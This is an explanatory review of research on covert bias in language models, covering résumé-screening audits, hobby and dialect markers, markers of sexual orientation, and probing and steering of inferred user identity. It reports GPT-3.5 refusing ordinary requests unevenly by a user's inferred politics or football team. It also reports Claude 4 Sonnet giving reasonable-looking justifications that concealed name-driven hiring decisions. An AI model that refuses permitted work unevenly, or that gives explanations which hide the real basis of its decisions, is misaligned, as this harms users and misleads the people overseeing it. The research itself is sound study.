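| Jobs | Chinese | White | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly held by men (25) | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Mostly held by women (25) | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Balanced (50) | 64.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| All (100) | 63% | 60% | 59% | 58% |

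Chinese men did best of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender, with an average rank of 1.32 in the comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring task. Indian men and women did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring. White people came second despite being a small minority in Singapore, so the models weren't just favouring the local majority.

Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores, but only in the Chinese and white groups when the models made comparisons. The models agreed fairly well on the order of the eight groups, with a coefficient between 0.42 and 0.73, where 1 means that every model produced the same order.

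The gaps behind these rankings are small. Chinese versions won about five percentage points more of their comparisons than Indian ones. In the scoring task, the average top-score rate was about 30 percent, far below the ideal, but the best and worst groups' rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points in the average model. When models gave no reasons, every group's average score was within 2.3 percent of the model's overall average, or less than two points on a score of 70. An employer who interviewed only the top scorers would still reject some applicants because of these small differences.

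Random variation probably accounts for some of the missing ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same scores in ten repeat runs, but other models' scores varied slightly, which is enough to break a tie. This variation shouldn't favour one group, however.

The prompt might also have caused some of the differences, since it told models to use the full range of scores and be precise. The researchers repeated the scoring task on four smaller models, once without that instruction and once with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups fell from 6.7 points to 6.4 in the first test and 6.1 in the second. A Chinese or white group scored highest in all eight runs, and a Malay or Indian group scored lowest in seven.

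Asking the models for a short explanation before their verdict didn't make them fairer. The average top-score rate fell from about 30 to 24 percent, and the gap between groups rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. The results varied too much between models to support the researchers' suggestion that explanations may amplify bias. In the scoring task, the gap widened in ten models and narrowed in eight, and none of the four tests for a consistent effect was significant.

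### Robotics clubs, captains and Mandarin

The win rates count as bias only if the added lines are irrelevant to the job. Membership in a robotics club, for example, may well be relevant to an engineering job. The researchers accept this, but point out that the groups ranked in much the same order for all three types of job. If relevance explained the gaps, the order should vary with the type of job.

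This is only a partial answer, because the three types differ in who usually does the job, and each mixes occupations that need very different skills. Jobs mostly held by women, for example, include both nursing and marketing. The leading group also changed more than the averages suggest. Chinese men came first in 15 of the 18 models for balanced jobs and in 12 for jobs mostly held by men, but in only 4 for jobs mostly held by women.

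The versions also differ in how often they include positions of responsibility, such as captain, president or patrol leader, which help in almost any job. Seven of the ten activities in the Chinese versions come with such a position, compared with three of the ten in the white versions, one in the Indian versions and none in the Malay versions. For example, a Chinese man's version and an Indian man's version both list a robotics club, but only the Chinese applicant is its hardware lead. The win rates follow nearly the same order, so a model that rewarded leadership and ignored ethnicity could produce much the same ranking.

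The researchers' best reply is a further test, covering 98 of the jobs and four models, in which they added only the language line to the résumés. They had already excluded job descriptions that asked for a particular language, and they showed the models each pair of résumés in both orders. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four models, leading the lowest group by 13.3 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and 0.8 points in Mistral Small.

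This rules out captaincies and robotics clubs as explanations, but it doesn't fully rule out job relevance. A nurse or an account manager who speaks Mandarin can serve more people in a country where most people are ethnic Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't mention the language. Still, these results are the least confounded in the experiment. If ethnicity is the reason for them, they support the view that the dialect findings belong to a general pattern, because Malay and Tamil speakers fared worse without writing in dialect.

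The comparison with the neutral résumé has a separate problem, because that résumé has no additional section. Every group beat it on average, which is unlikely to reflect bias in favour of every group. In the language test, even GPT-5 mini's least successful group won about 76 percent of its comparisons, probably because the model gave credit for an extra skill. A win rate above 0.5 against the neutral résumé is therefore poor evidence of bias. Comparisons between groups are more informative, because every version in the main experiment has all four lines.

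Résumé length probably doesn't explain the gaps between groups. Longer résumés didn't win more often (the average correlation was −0.02), and they scored slightly lower. But the experiment had no résumés with a full section that pointed to no particular group. Kline and colleagues' audit included such résumés, which listed political or academic clubs.

### Pastimes as signs of class

Hobbies can also suggest how much money a family has. Dressage and sailing, which both appear in the white versions, are expensive. A model that favoured them might be responding to wealth, as human employers sometimes do.

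In *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016) studied large American law firms using applications that differed in small signs of class background. According to ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?*, the richer applicant sailed, played polo and liked classical music, while the poorer one ran track, played pick-up soccer and liked country music. Some other signs were less subtle, such as an award for athletes on financial aid.

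The 316 applications brought 22 interview invitations:

| Applicant | Invitations |
|---|---|
| Higher-class man | 13 |
| Higher-class woman | 3 |
| Lower-class man | 1 |
| Lower-class woman | 5 |

To find out why, Rivera and Tilcsik interviewed lawyers and ran a survey experiment. Lawyers thought that applicants from richer families would fit in better with the firm and its clients. For women, a second stereotype cancelled this advantage, because lawyers expected women from rich families to be less committed to a demanding career. Even with so few invitations, the advantage for men is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between three and five invitations among the women could easily be.

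The effect seems to be much weaker in ordinary jobs. For *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, Thomas (2018) sent 2,096 résumés for sales, customer service, administrative and clerical jobs in four American cities. Each employer received two résumés, one listing a classical music club, a tennis league, jazz festivals and gourmet cooking, and the other a country music club, a bowling league, bluegrass concerts and barbecuing. All the applicants had typically white surnames. A survey of 401 people confirmed that the first set of interests made an applicant seem higher-class.

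Expensive tastes helped only women applying for jobs that involve customers. For these jobs, women with expensive tastes got a positive reply 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent for women with cheaper tastes. That difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, though the evidence was stronger for formal interview requests. Tastes made no reliable difference for men, or for women applying for jobs that don't involve customers. Thomas notes that the effect is much smaller than that of race in earlier audits.

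In a follow-up survey, 1,428 hiring managers rated the same résumés on five-point scales. They rated the tennis players 0.15 points more polished, 0.05 points more competent and 0.06 points less warm. A hobby can therefore help or hurt the same applicant, depending on what the employer is looking for. Models trained on human writing may have learned the same associations, in which case part of an apparent ethnic gap could come from class.

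Class and ethnicity can be hard to separate even in principle, as caste in India illustrates. *Making the Elite* (2022) quotes "What are your favorite hobbies?" as a question that personnel managers at multinational companies ask applicants there. Records from an elite Indian college showed a large caste gap in graduates' earnings. Most of the gap arose in the last round of hiring, a personal interview about matters like hobbies and family rather than technical skills. Nobody varied the hobbies experimentally, so it is unknown how much of the gap they explain, but an interviewer could plausibly reject an applicant because of the group a hobby suggests.

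### Activities that match the name

On a real résumé, the name and the activities often suggest the same group. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested the effect of changing both together on four embedding models, which rank résumés by how closely the text matches a job description.

At first, the résumés differed only in the applicant's first name, and the surname was always Williams. A language model then added awards, clubs and volunteering to suit the applicant's race and gender. On the same product manager's résumé, it made Latoya Williams a mentor at Black Girls Code and a member of a Black students' association, and it made Heather Williams a mentor at Girls Who Code.

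Their measure, exclusion, starts with the résumés that best match a job and counts how many drop out of the top group after the change. With names alone, about 46 percent of the résumés in the top five dropped out. Changing the activities as well raised exclusion further, on average over the models and several sizes of top group:

| Change to the applicant | Extra exclusion from activities, percentage points |
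|---|---|
| White to Black | 16.4 |
| Black to white | 2.9 |
| Man to woman | 9.4 |
| Woman to man | 8.1 |

Exclusion of a résumé is weak evidence of prejudice on its own, because these models react to almost any change. Replacing a name with another from the same group pushed out résumés about as often as changing the group did. Adding ten typing errors also had an effect, and in Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73 percent of the résumés in the top five. The models also favored different groups. White men appeared most often near the top for 73 percent of job advertisements in Mistral's model, while white women did so for 48 percent in Cohere's.

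The activities did more than five times as much damage when an applicant was changed from white to Black as when the change went the other way. Instability in the models alone should affect both directions about equally, so the difference suggests that the Black versions matched the job descriptions less well.

The subject matter could still be the reason, since a sentence about a cultural association may have less in common with a job advertisement than a sentence about encouraging students to take up engineering. The added lines also often contain the word "Black", so they are partly overt labels. The same is true of the affiliation lines that Keita and colleagues used, one of which mentions the National Society of Black Engineers. A cleaner test would use activities that suggest a group without naming it, and match them for relevance to the job.

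### Football fans and refused requests

An assistant can also treat a user differently because of a pastime, even when it is not judging an application. The earliest example here, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5, the model free ChatGPT users had at the time. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, for example of a woman called Sarah who supports the Minnesota Vikings, an American football team. The user then asked for something the model sometimes refused, such as an explanation of how people cheat on tests or an argument for a divisive policy.

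GPT-3.5 adjusted its refusals to a user's stated politics. It refused conservative requests 44 percent of the time when the user was a conservative and 76 percent when the user was a liberal. For liberal requests, the figures were 68 and 40 percent. Li and colleagues then asked whether it treated football fans as if they had stated their politics too. For each fan, they compared the pattern of refusals across all the requests with the patterns for the two political groups:

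score = correlation with conservatives' refusals − correlation with liberals' refusals

A higher score means the model treated the fan more like a conservative. Scores tended to be higher for teams with more Republican supporters, with a correlation of 0.42, so the politics of a team's supporters explained a little under a fifth of the variation between teams. The model treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, whose supporters are among the most conservative, much like declared conservatives.

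GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in every category, including requests with no political content, so politics doesn't explain the result. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, they received 5 percent more refusals for banned information, 7 percent more for conservative requests and 10 percent more for liberal ones. These differences could come from the particular biographies used, which GPT-3.5 wrote, five for each team. When the researchers compared two sets of biographies for the same racial group, refusals of banned information differed significantly between the sets. Refusals of political requests did not, so the wording of the biographies is a less likely explanation for the political differences.

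The biographies mention things besides football, such as where the fan grew up, so a model could infer a fan's politics from region rather than team. Comparing two teams from the same city partly controls for this. In Los Angeles, 47 percent of Rams fans who identify with a party are Republicans, compared with 41 percent of Chargers fans. In New York, the figures are 40 percent for the Jets and 38 percent for the Giants. GPT-3.5 treated fans of the more Republican team as more conservative in both cities, but two pairs of teams are too few to rule out chance.

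## Markers of sexual orientation and gender identity

A first name can suggest someone's race, gender or age, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the person is gay. Parents choose names before anyone knows a child's orientation, so gay and straight people from the same background have much the same names. Many transgender people choose a new name, but a reader who sees only that name can infer their gender, not that they are transgender. Researchers studying bias against either group therefore can't rely on first names, the marker used in most studies of race.

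Indirect markers of sexual orientation tend to be too strong or too weak. A man's mention of his husband is almost as explicit as an overt label. Slang and pastimes are subtler, but many straight people share them.

### A gay student group on a résumé

In the best-known experiment on employers, reported in *Pride and Prejudice*, Tilcsik (2011) sent pairs of fictitious résumés in response to 1,769 job postings in seven American states. One résumé in each pair listed a role in a gay campus organisation. The other listed a liberal campus group as a control, because an employer might reject a gay activist for his politics rather than his orientation.

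The applicants who seemed gay got a callback 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent for the others, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). This gap of 4.3 percentage points was wider than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found for Black-sounding names, though the two experiments covered different places and years. Most of the gap came from southern and midwestern states such as Florida and Ohio, and it was very small in California, Nevada, New York and Pennsylvania.

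*Discrimination against Queer Women in the U.S. Workforce*, a later audit, found that women whose résumés suggested they were LGBTQ got fewer interview invitations than women who seemed straight. By contrast, Kline and colleagues found no significant average effect of listing an LGBTQ high-school club on résumés sent to very large companies. Because the results depend so much on place and employer, they don't provide a single human benchmark for a language model. An audit of a model could instead name different states in the prompt and check whether the model's decisions follow the regional pattern. None of the model experiments below replicates Tilcsik's design, although doing so would take few resources.

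### Two names in a conversation

The names of a couple can indicate the partners' sexual orientation, although a single name cannot. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, gave three models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) dialogues from film scripts and asked how the two speakers were related. The models chose from 13 options, of which "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" counted as romantic.

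All the dialogues were originally between a man and a woman. For the gender test, the researchers kept the 271 that had no explicit clue to the speakers' gender, such as "sir" or "father". They replaced the speakers' names with pairs drawn from lists of about 30 names for each of four racial groups. The names ranged from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female.

The main measure was recall, the share of romantic dialogues that a model labelled as romantic. Recall was lower when the two names were of the same gender than when they were of different genders, and it was lowest for two men's names. Llama 2 7B missed more same-gender couples, but its romantic labels were about as accurate for them as for other couples, with precision (the share of those labels that were correct) varying only between 0.78 and 0.84.

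Recall hardly changed when the researchers gave the man's part a woman's name and the woman's part a man's name. So the cause probably isn't a mismatch between names and lines, which could confuse a model if film-makers write different lines for men and women.

Asian names provide further evidence that the models were responding to gender. The difference in recall between two women and a mixed pair was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names than for white and Black ones. Sancheti and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, to identify the gender of each name in Llama 2 7B. It was right 99.9 percent of the time for white names, 96.4 percent for Black names and 80.5 percent for Hispanic names. For Asian names it was right 53.3 percent of the time, no better than always guessing the more common gender. A model can't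 distinguish same-gender pairs from mixed ones if it doesn't encode the gender each name suggests.

The especially low recall for two men may not reflect a stronger bias against gay men. When the researchers replaced one speaker's name with "X", recall was higher if the remaining name was a woman's. The models may instead associate women with romance, as many films do.

Whether this is bias depends on how clear the dialogues were. Most couples are a man and a woman, so the speakers' genders are real evidence about whether they are a couple. A model can reasonably use that evidence when the lines are vague, but the names shouldn't matter when the lines make the romance obvious. The main results combine both cases, and many of the dialogues were evidently hard for these models. With both names hidden, Llama 2 7B recognised 69 percent of the couples, Llama 2 13B 30 percent and Mistral 7B 20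 percent. None of the dialogues was written for a same-gender couple, so the experiment also can't show how well the models recognise such couples from the way they actually talk.

An error of this type could still put people at a disadvantage. Sancheti and colleagues give the example of an advertising system that identifies married couples from social media and offers them cheap home loans. If it overlooked same-gender couples, they would not see the offer.

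### A husband or a boyfriend

Mentioning a partner is the most direct way to hint at orientation. Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite questions from the stereotype benchmark BBQ without naming the groups. The result is the other benchmark called ImplicitBBQ. One original question introduces a gay man and a lesbian woman as speakers at an AIDS awareness event and asks who is HIV positive. In the new version, the speakers are Paul, who came with his husband, and Jasmine, who came with her wife.

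GPT-4o's accuracy on the 864 questions about sexual orientation fell from 95.0 to 87.8 percent when the identity was implied instead of labeled. This was the largest fall in any of the six categories, while accuracy rose slightly for religion and social class. Wagh and Srivastava conclude that GPT-4o answers cautiously when an identity is labeled but relies on stereotypes when it is only implied.

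The other scores they published don't support that explanation for orientation. BBQ mixes questions that the text settles with questions that it leaves open. Besides accuracy, Wagh and Srivastava report how well GPT-4o distinguished the two types, and these scores are precise enough to work out the number of questions behind them. After the rewriting, for example, GPT-4o recognised 88.89 percent of the open questions, which is 8 out of 9. When it named a person, the text did settle the answer 99.88 percent of the time, which is 855 out of 856. The same calculation for the original questions completes the table:

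| | Group named | Partner mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the text settles | 432 | 855 |
| Questions that the text leaves open | 432 | 9 |
| Errors about whether the text settles the answer | 41 | 1 |
| Errors in which GPT-4o named the wrong person | 2 | 104 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 87.8% |

If the published scores are right, the rewritten set had almost no open questions left, although Wagh and Srivastava say it has the same balance as the original. GPT-4o gave an unsupported answer to an open question only once. Nearly all its other errors were on questions with a definite answer, where it picked the wrong one of two people. The rewriting may have made it unclear who did what, or left some answers that no longer matched the text. The 7-point fall is therefore poor evidence of covert bias.

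Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, tested how mentioning a person's partner affected restaurant recommendations. They built a recommender on BERT, a small early language model, using Yelp reviews from seven North American cities. They then asked it for a table for "my brother and his boyfriend" or "my sister and her boyfriend", varying the gender of both people to separate the effect of the couple being same-sex from the effect of the word "boyfriend".

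Shen and colleagues found that the recommender associated same-gender couples more strongly with nightlife, including casinos and dive bars, and associated gay bars with two men. A request for a restaurant gives no reason to recommend a casino, though some couples might welcome a gay bar. The study plots these associations as scores and doesn't report rates, so it is hard to judge how often a couple would have noticed. It is now mainly of historical interest, since current assistants work very differently.

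### Inclusive wording and queer slang

People's writing can also hint at their sexual orientation, much as dialect hints at race. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, a Queer in AI workshop paper, Tint (2025) measured the emotional tone of replies from seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. A classifier scored each reply for 28 emotions and neutral tones, such as joy, approval and annoyance.

One experiment used 1,398 pairs of questions from Quora. The two questions in a pair meant the same thing, but GPT-4o had judged one to be more heteronormative, meaning its wording treated being straight or following traditional gender roles as the norm. For example, one question might say "boyfriend" and the other "partner". All seven models replied with more positive emotion to the less heteronormative version. Replies to the more heteronormative version were more often neutral or guarded, perhaps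 because its wording triggered the models' safety training.

This result favours inclusive language, but it is weak evidence about how models treat gay users. Many straight people say "partner", and the search terms included words unrelated to orientation, like "policewoman" and "mankind". The automatic sorting also produced some strange classifications, such as labelling a question about why people hate Hillary Clinton as heteronormative.

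Tint's experiment on slang gave the opposite result. Tint used an embedding model to convert 57 queer slang terms into lists of numbers, then measured how close each question in 500 random pairs of Quora questions was to the cluster of slang terms. In all seven models, questions closer to the cluster drew more negative and less positive replies. The drop in approval was especially consistent.

However, few random Quora questions are likely to contain queer slang. A question could be close to the cluster because it was about sex or relationships, or because its tone was casual. Tint acknowledges that the models may have been reacting to slang in general. Some queer slang also comes from African American English, so even a real penalty could partly be a response to that dialect. A matched guise test would be more convincing. It would give a model the same message in plain English, in queer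 slang and in equally casual slang with no link to gay people.

Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or neutral way, are a particular problem for software that detects harmful speech. The same word can be abusive from one writer and not from another. Tint suggests that safety filters may therefore affect queer people most, and cites a 2024 paper by Rebecca Dorn and colleagues whose title reports a "gender-queer dialect bias" in harmful speech detection. A filter could wrongly flag reclaimed slurs because it ignores context, without associating any stereotype with the writer.

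### Invented characters

When models invent people, their output also shows which orientation they treat as the default. This isn't covert bias in the strict sense, because the prompt contains no marker of orientation.

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five older models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2.0. They call their approach "laissez-faire" because the prompts did not specify the characters' race, gender or orientation. One prompt asked for a story about two American romantic partners on a date.

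Fewer than 3 percent of the stories in Shieh and colleagues' study showed a couple who weren't heterosexual. Couples of two women typically appeared about 28 percent as often as their share of the US population would predict, and couples of two nonbinary people about 4 percent as often. The study also found stereotyped roles in the stories, but those findings mostly concern race and gender, whereas the problem for sexual orientation was that gay characters rarely appeared.

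Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, found the reverse. They gave four models a first name and asked for a 200-word description of the person, followed by a list of attributes. One attribute was sexual orientation, with the options heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual. GPT-4o mini made 93.0 percent of the people with men's names and 89.4 percent of those with women's names gay or bisexual. The most common answers show a further pattern:

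| Model | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | homosexual, 60% | bisexual, 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | homosexual, 89% | bisexual, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | homosexual, 80% | bisexual, 81% |
| Command R+ | homosexual, 77% | homosexual, 81% |

The list of options probably explains part of this. Two of the three options aren't heterosexual, so a model choosing at random would describe 67 percent of people as gay or bisexual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing these options may have drawn attention to them. They also suggest that human raters may have favoured answers that include sexual minorities, though they didn't test this.

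The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Writers rarely mention that a character is straight, so when a text states a character's orientation, that character is more likely than usual not to be straight. A model that had learned this pattern would produce both results, writing about straight couples when the prompt didn't mention orientation and about gay people when the prompt required an orientation. Researchers could test this by asking the same models for the same profiles with and without the line about orientation.

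Wang and colleagues' results also show that a label for age and a marker of age can lead a model to assign different sexual orientations. When the prompt asked for a Baby Boomer, someone born between 1946 and 1964, GPT-4o mini made the person heterosexual 98 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when the prompt gave only a name typical of that generation. The label evoked a stereotype of older people that the names mostly did not.

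### When the prompt names the group

Studies that use overt labels are more common, and their results are mixed. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked three models and 97 people how society sees various groups. The models and the people both gave less favourable ratings for bisexual and nonbinary people than for most other groups, though the models' ratings were generally more favourable than the people's. When the models wrote stories, they often gave bisexual and nonbinary characters lives full of hardship, and in one story villagers call a bisexual character "a threat to the village's morals".

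In *QueerGen*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) had 14 models complete sentences about people such as "the gay neighbor" or "the neighbor". The oldest designs, BERT and RoBERTa, produced the harshest completions about people with a queer label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to produce slightly more toxic completions when the sentence had no label, which suggests that a label makes the output of newer models more cautious.

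With a recent assistant, the difference is mostly one of attention. Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, took 50 real questions that people had sent to therapists and put them to ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026. Each question appeared in its original form, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was, for example, a lesbian. The researchers ran every version three times and counted a behaviour if it occurred at least once:

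| Behaviour | No identity stated | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the person's identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Dwelt on identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treated the person unfairly | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Refused to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions. In one of the two unfair cases, a gay man asked how to cope with depression caused by chronic pain, and ChatGPT added generalisations about how gay men cope, although he hadn't connected the depression with his orientation.

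In the single case in the first column, a woman who had said nothing about her orientation asked whether the voices in her head would stop, and ChatGPT answered as if she had said she was bisexual. It might have inferred this from her question, but the researchers used the ordinary ChatGPT app, which can carry information from earlier chats, so the detail could have come from another test.

None of these studies establishes that models respond favourably to an explicit label for sexual orientation but harshly to a hint of it, as Hofmann and colleagues found for race. Establishing this would require testing the same model with both an overt label and a marker subtle enough to count as covert, while keeping everything else the same.

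### Pastimes as the only hint

The Singapore researchers used a pastime alone to hint at someone's gender, but none of the experiments described here does this for orientation. The results for labels can't replace such a test. In Ostrow and Lopez's study, Gemini described gay men as "fashionable" and "artistic", but this doesn't mean that it would assume an artistic man is gay, or treat him differently if it did.

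Any effect might also be small, because most pastimes are weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of male applicants are gay and that an interest in musical theatre is four times as common among gay men as among straight men. The chance that an applicant with this interest is gay is then

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.20 / 1.15 ≈ 17 percent.

Five out of six such applicants would be straight, and the interest would raise the chance that a man was gay by about 12 percentage points. Suppose a model cut the callback rate by 4.3 points for a man it knew to be gay, as employers did in Tilcsik's study. If it applied this penalty in proportion to the probability, the interest would lower an applicant's callback rate by only about half a point. Gao and colleagues detected racial gaps of roughly that size, but with 24,024 pairs of applicants. A model that relied on a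 crude stereotype could show a larger effect.

Musical theatre on a man's résumé may suggest that he is gay, but it may also suggest confidence in front of an audience or a well-off family. Putting the same line on women's résumés would help separate these explanations, since confidence and family wealth apply to women too. A penalty only for men would suggest bias based on sexual orientation, but it could equally be a penalty for men who don't seem masculine, whether or not the model infers that they are gay.

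## How models represent a group they have inferred

A model that marks down an applicant for a hobby may have inferred the applicant's group, or it may be reacting only to the hobby. Researchers can seldom tell which from its answers alone. If they have a copy of the model, they can also examine the calculations it makes between receiving a question and answering it, and several teams have found signs there that the model had inferred race or gender.

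### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for texts that share a feature, such as being in French, often lie in roughly the same direction from the points for other texts.

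A linear probe predicts a property, such as a user's race, from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from texts for which the property is known, such as messages from users who have stated their race, and fit a set of weights for each group, with one weight per activation. To score a group, the probe multiplies each activation by that group's weight for it and adds up the results. It then picks the group with the highest score. Each group's weights also define a direction in the space of activations.

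A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations as it runs, and see whether the output changes. If adding the direction for "woman" changes the model's advice, later layers respond to that direction. But adding a large multiple can produce activations that no real text would, so an effect of steering doesn't prove that ordinary text has the same effect.

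### Chats about miso soup and beer

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used both methods on 14,000 scripted chats. In each, a simulated user greeted the model and then asked for advice six times, mentioning a food, drink, hobby or character trait each time. The items were neutral in some chats, such as bread or watching films, and stereotypical of one group in others, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men. Most of the 404 stereotypical items came from social science articles. The researchers ran the chats on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which are all open models.

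The researchers trained the probes only on greetings. Some greetings stated an identity ("Hi, I'm an asian woman"), while others, like "Hello", gave no information, and the probes could classify them that way. The researchers then used these probes, trained on overt statements of identity, on chats that contained only covert markers. They added the sentence "I think the race of this user is" to each chat and applied the probe at that point.

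The table gives the share of chats in which the probe chose the stereotyped group after all six requests:

| Group the items suggest | Gemma, neutral items | Gemma, stereotypical items | Llama, neutral items | Llama, stereotypical items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4% | 98.8% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Black | 28.1% | 87.0% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% |
| White | 7.9% | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
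| Women | 35.6% | 92.6% | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Men | 60.6% | 71.9% | 0.3% | 10.9% |

In OLMo, the readings for race and gender barely moved, and the probe never chose "Asian" or "Black".

Users would have learned almost nothing about this by asking. When a user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", Gemma never named the stereotyped group, and the other two models named it at most about 2 percent of the time.

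Llama revealed more of what it had inferred when requests were indirect, such as one for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. After stereotypically Asian items, 25.8 percent of its answers to these requests named only Asian people, compared with 2.1 percent after neutral items. The share naming only Hispanic people rose from zero after neutral items to 34.3 percent after stereotypically Hispanic ones. Gemma's figures were 0.2 and 1.1 percent, although its probe readings were far higher. The strength of a probe reading therefore poorly predicts how much the inference affects the answers a user receives. However, items associated with women raised the share of Gemma's answers that referred to the user as a woman from 20 to 40 percent.

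### When the user has stated another identity

In other chats, the user stated one identity and then mentioned items associated with another. The probe's reading of Gemma often matched the identity associated with the items. When users said they were white and then talked about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified them as Asian in 68 percent of chats and as white in 32 percent. When the items were neutral, it classified them as white every time. Stereotypically white items had much less effect on the probe's results for users who had stated another race.

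The conflict also affected Gemma's answers. Gemma correctly identified Black users' race 72 percent of the time after neutral items but only 26 percent after Asian items, though it didn't call them Asian instead. Llama's errors were mainly about gender, and its probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of chats.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering them towards the stated identity. They added the probe's weights, multiplied by a constant, to the activations in ten of the later layers. By the end of the chats, each steered model gave the stated group a higher probability than the alternatives in more than 77 percent of cases, and in every case for many groups. When the constant was too large, the model just repeated the group's name.

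Steering towards "no information", the label for users who had stated nothing, mostly failed. Answers to indirect requests named the stereotyped group more often than before steering. One possible reason is that adding a direction leaves the inferred group in the activations. Another is that the probe had learned "no information" from short greetings, which have little in common with a long chat about soup.

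### Word counts and leading questions

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has detected something the model inferred. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a study by Yida Chen and colleagues, whose probes read users' age, gender, education and social class from Llama 2 with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences in the users' messages did about as well. The role-played users' wording revealed these traits, so the probes' accuracy was no evidence that Llama had inferred them.

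The scripted chats are less open to this objection, because the probes learned from greetings that never mention miso soup. Without using a probe, Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers after the added sentence about race. In Gemma, "Asian" was the most probable of the four races in 98.4 percent of chats with Asian items and 0.8 percent of those with neutral ones.

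The added sentence remains a source of doubt because it invites a guess. The readings show that Gemma can infer race from a few tastes when a text calls for it, but not that it had already done so while recommending restaurants. A small case study in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has the same limit. It looks for the neurons that connect a user's liking for heavy weights with an inferred gender, but it has the model fill in the gender on a mock Wikipedia page.

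Low readings are also hard to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the number of examples, the share of texts that contain any evidence of the group, and how the groups are arranged in the model's representation space. A weak probe can make a biased model look unbiased. OLMo's probe failed to recover even a stated race in about a quarter of neutral chats, so its zero for Asian items may be due more to the probe than to the model. Gemma's age probe had the opposite fault and classified the user as a child in every neutral chat.

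### Realistic details in a hiring prompt

Probes and steering matter more if the inferred group changes a decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began by putting names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman on 111 real résumés from IT workers and asking models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

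They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the prompts kept the same instructions against bias. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no.

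Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. To test whether the praise for diverse backgrounds on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

Asking for a short written justification before the decision removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded high selectivity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found a justification that mentioned race or gender.

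Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering. They again found no mention of race or gender in its responses to the 63 résumés on which its decision depended on the name and pronouns. One résumé described an IT specialist with a long military career. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model judged that the skills would transfer and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it rejected the applicant, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

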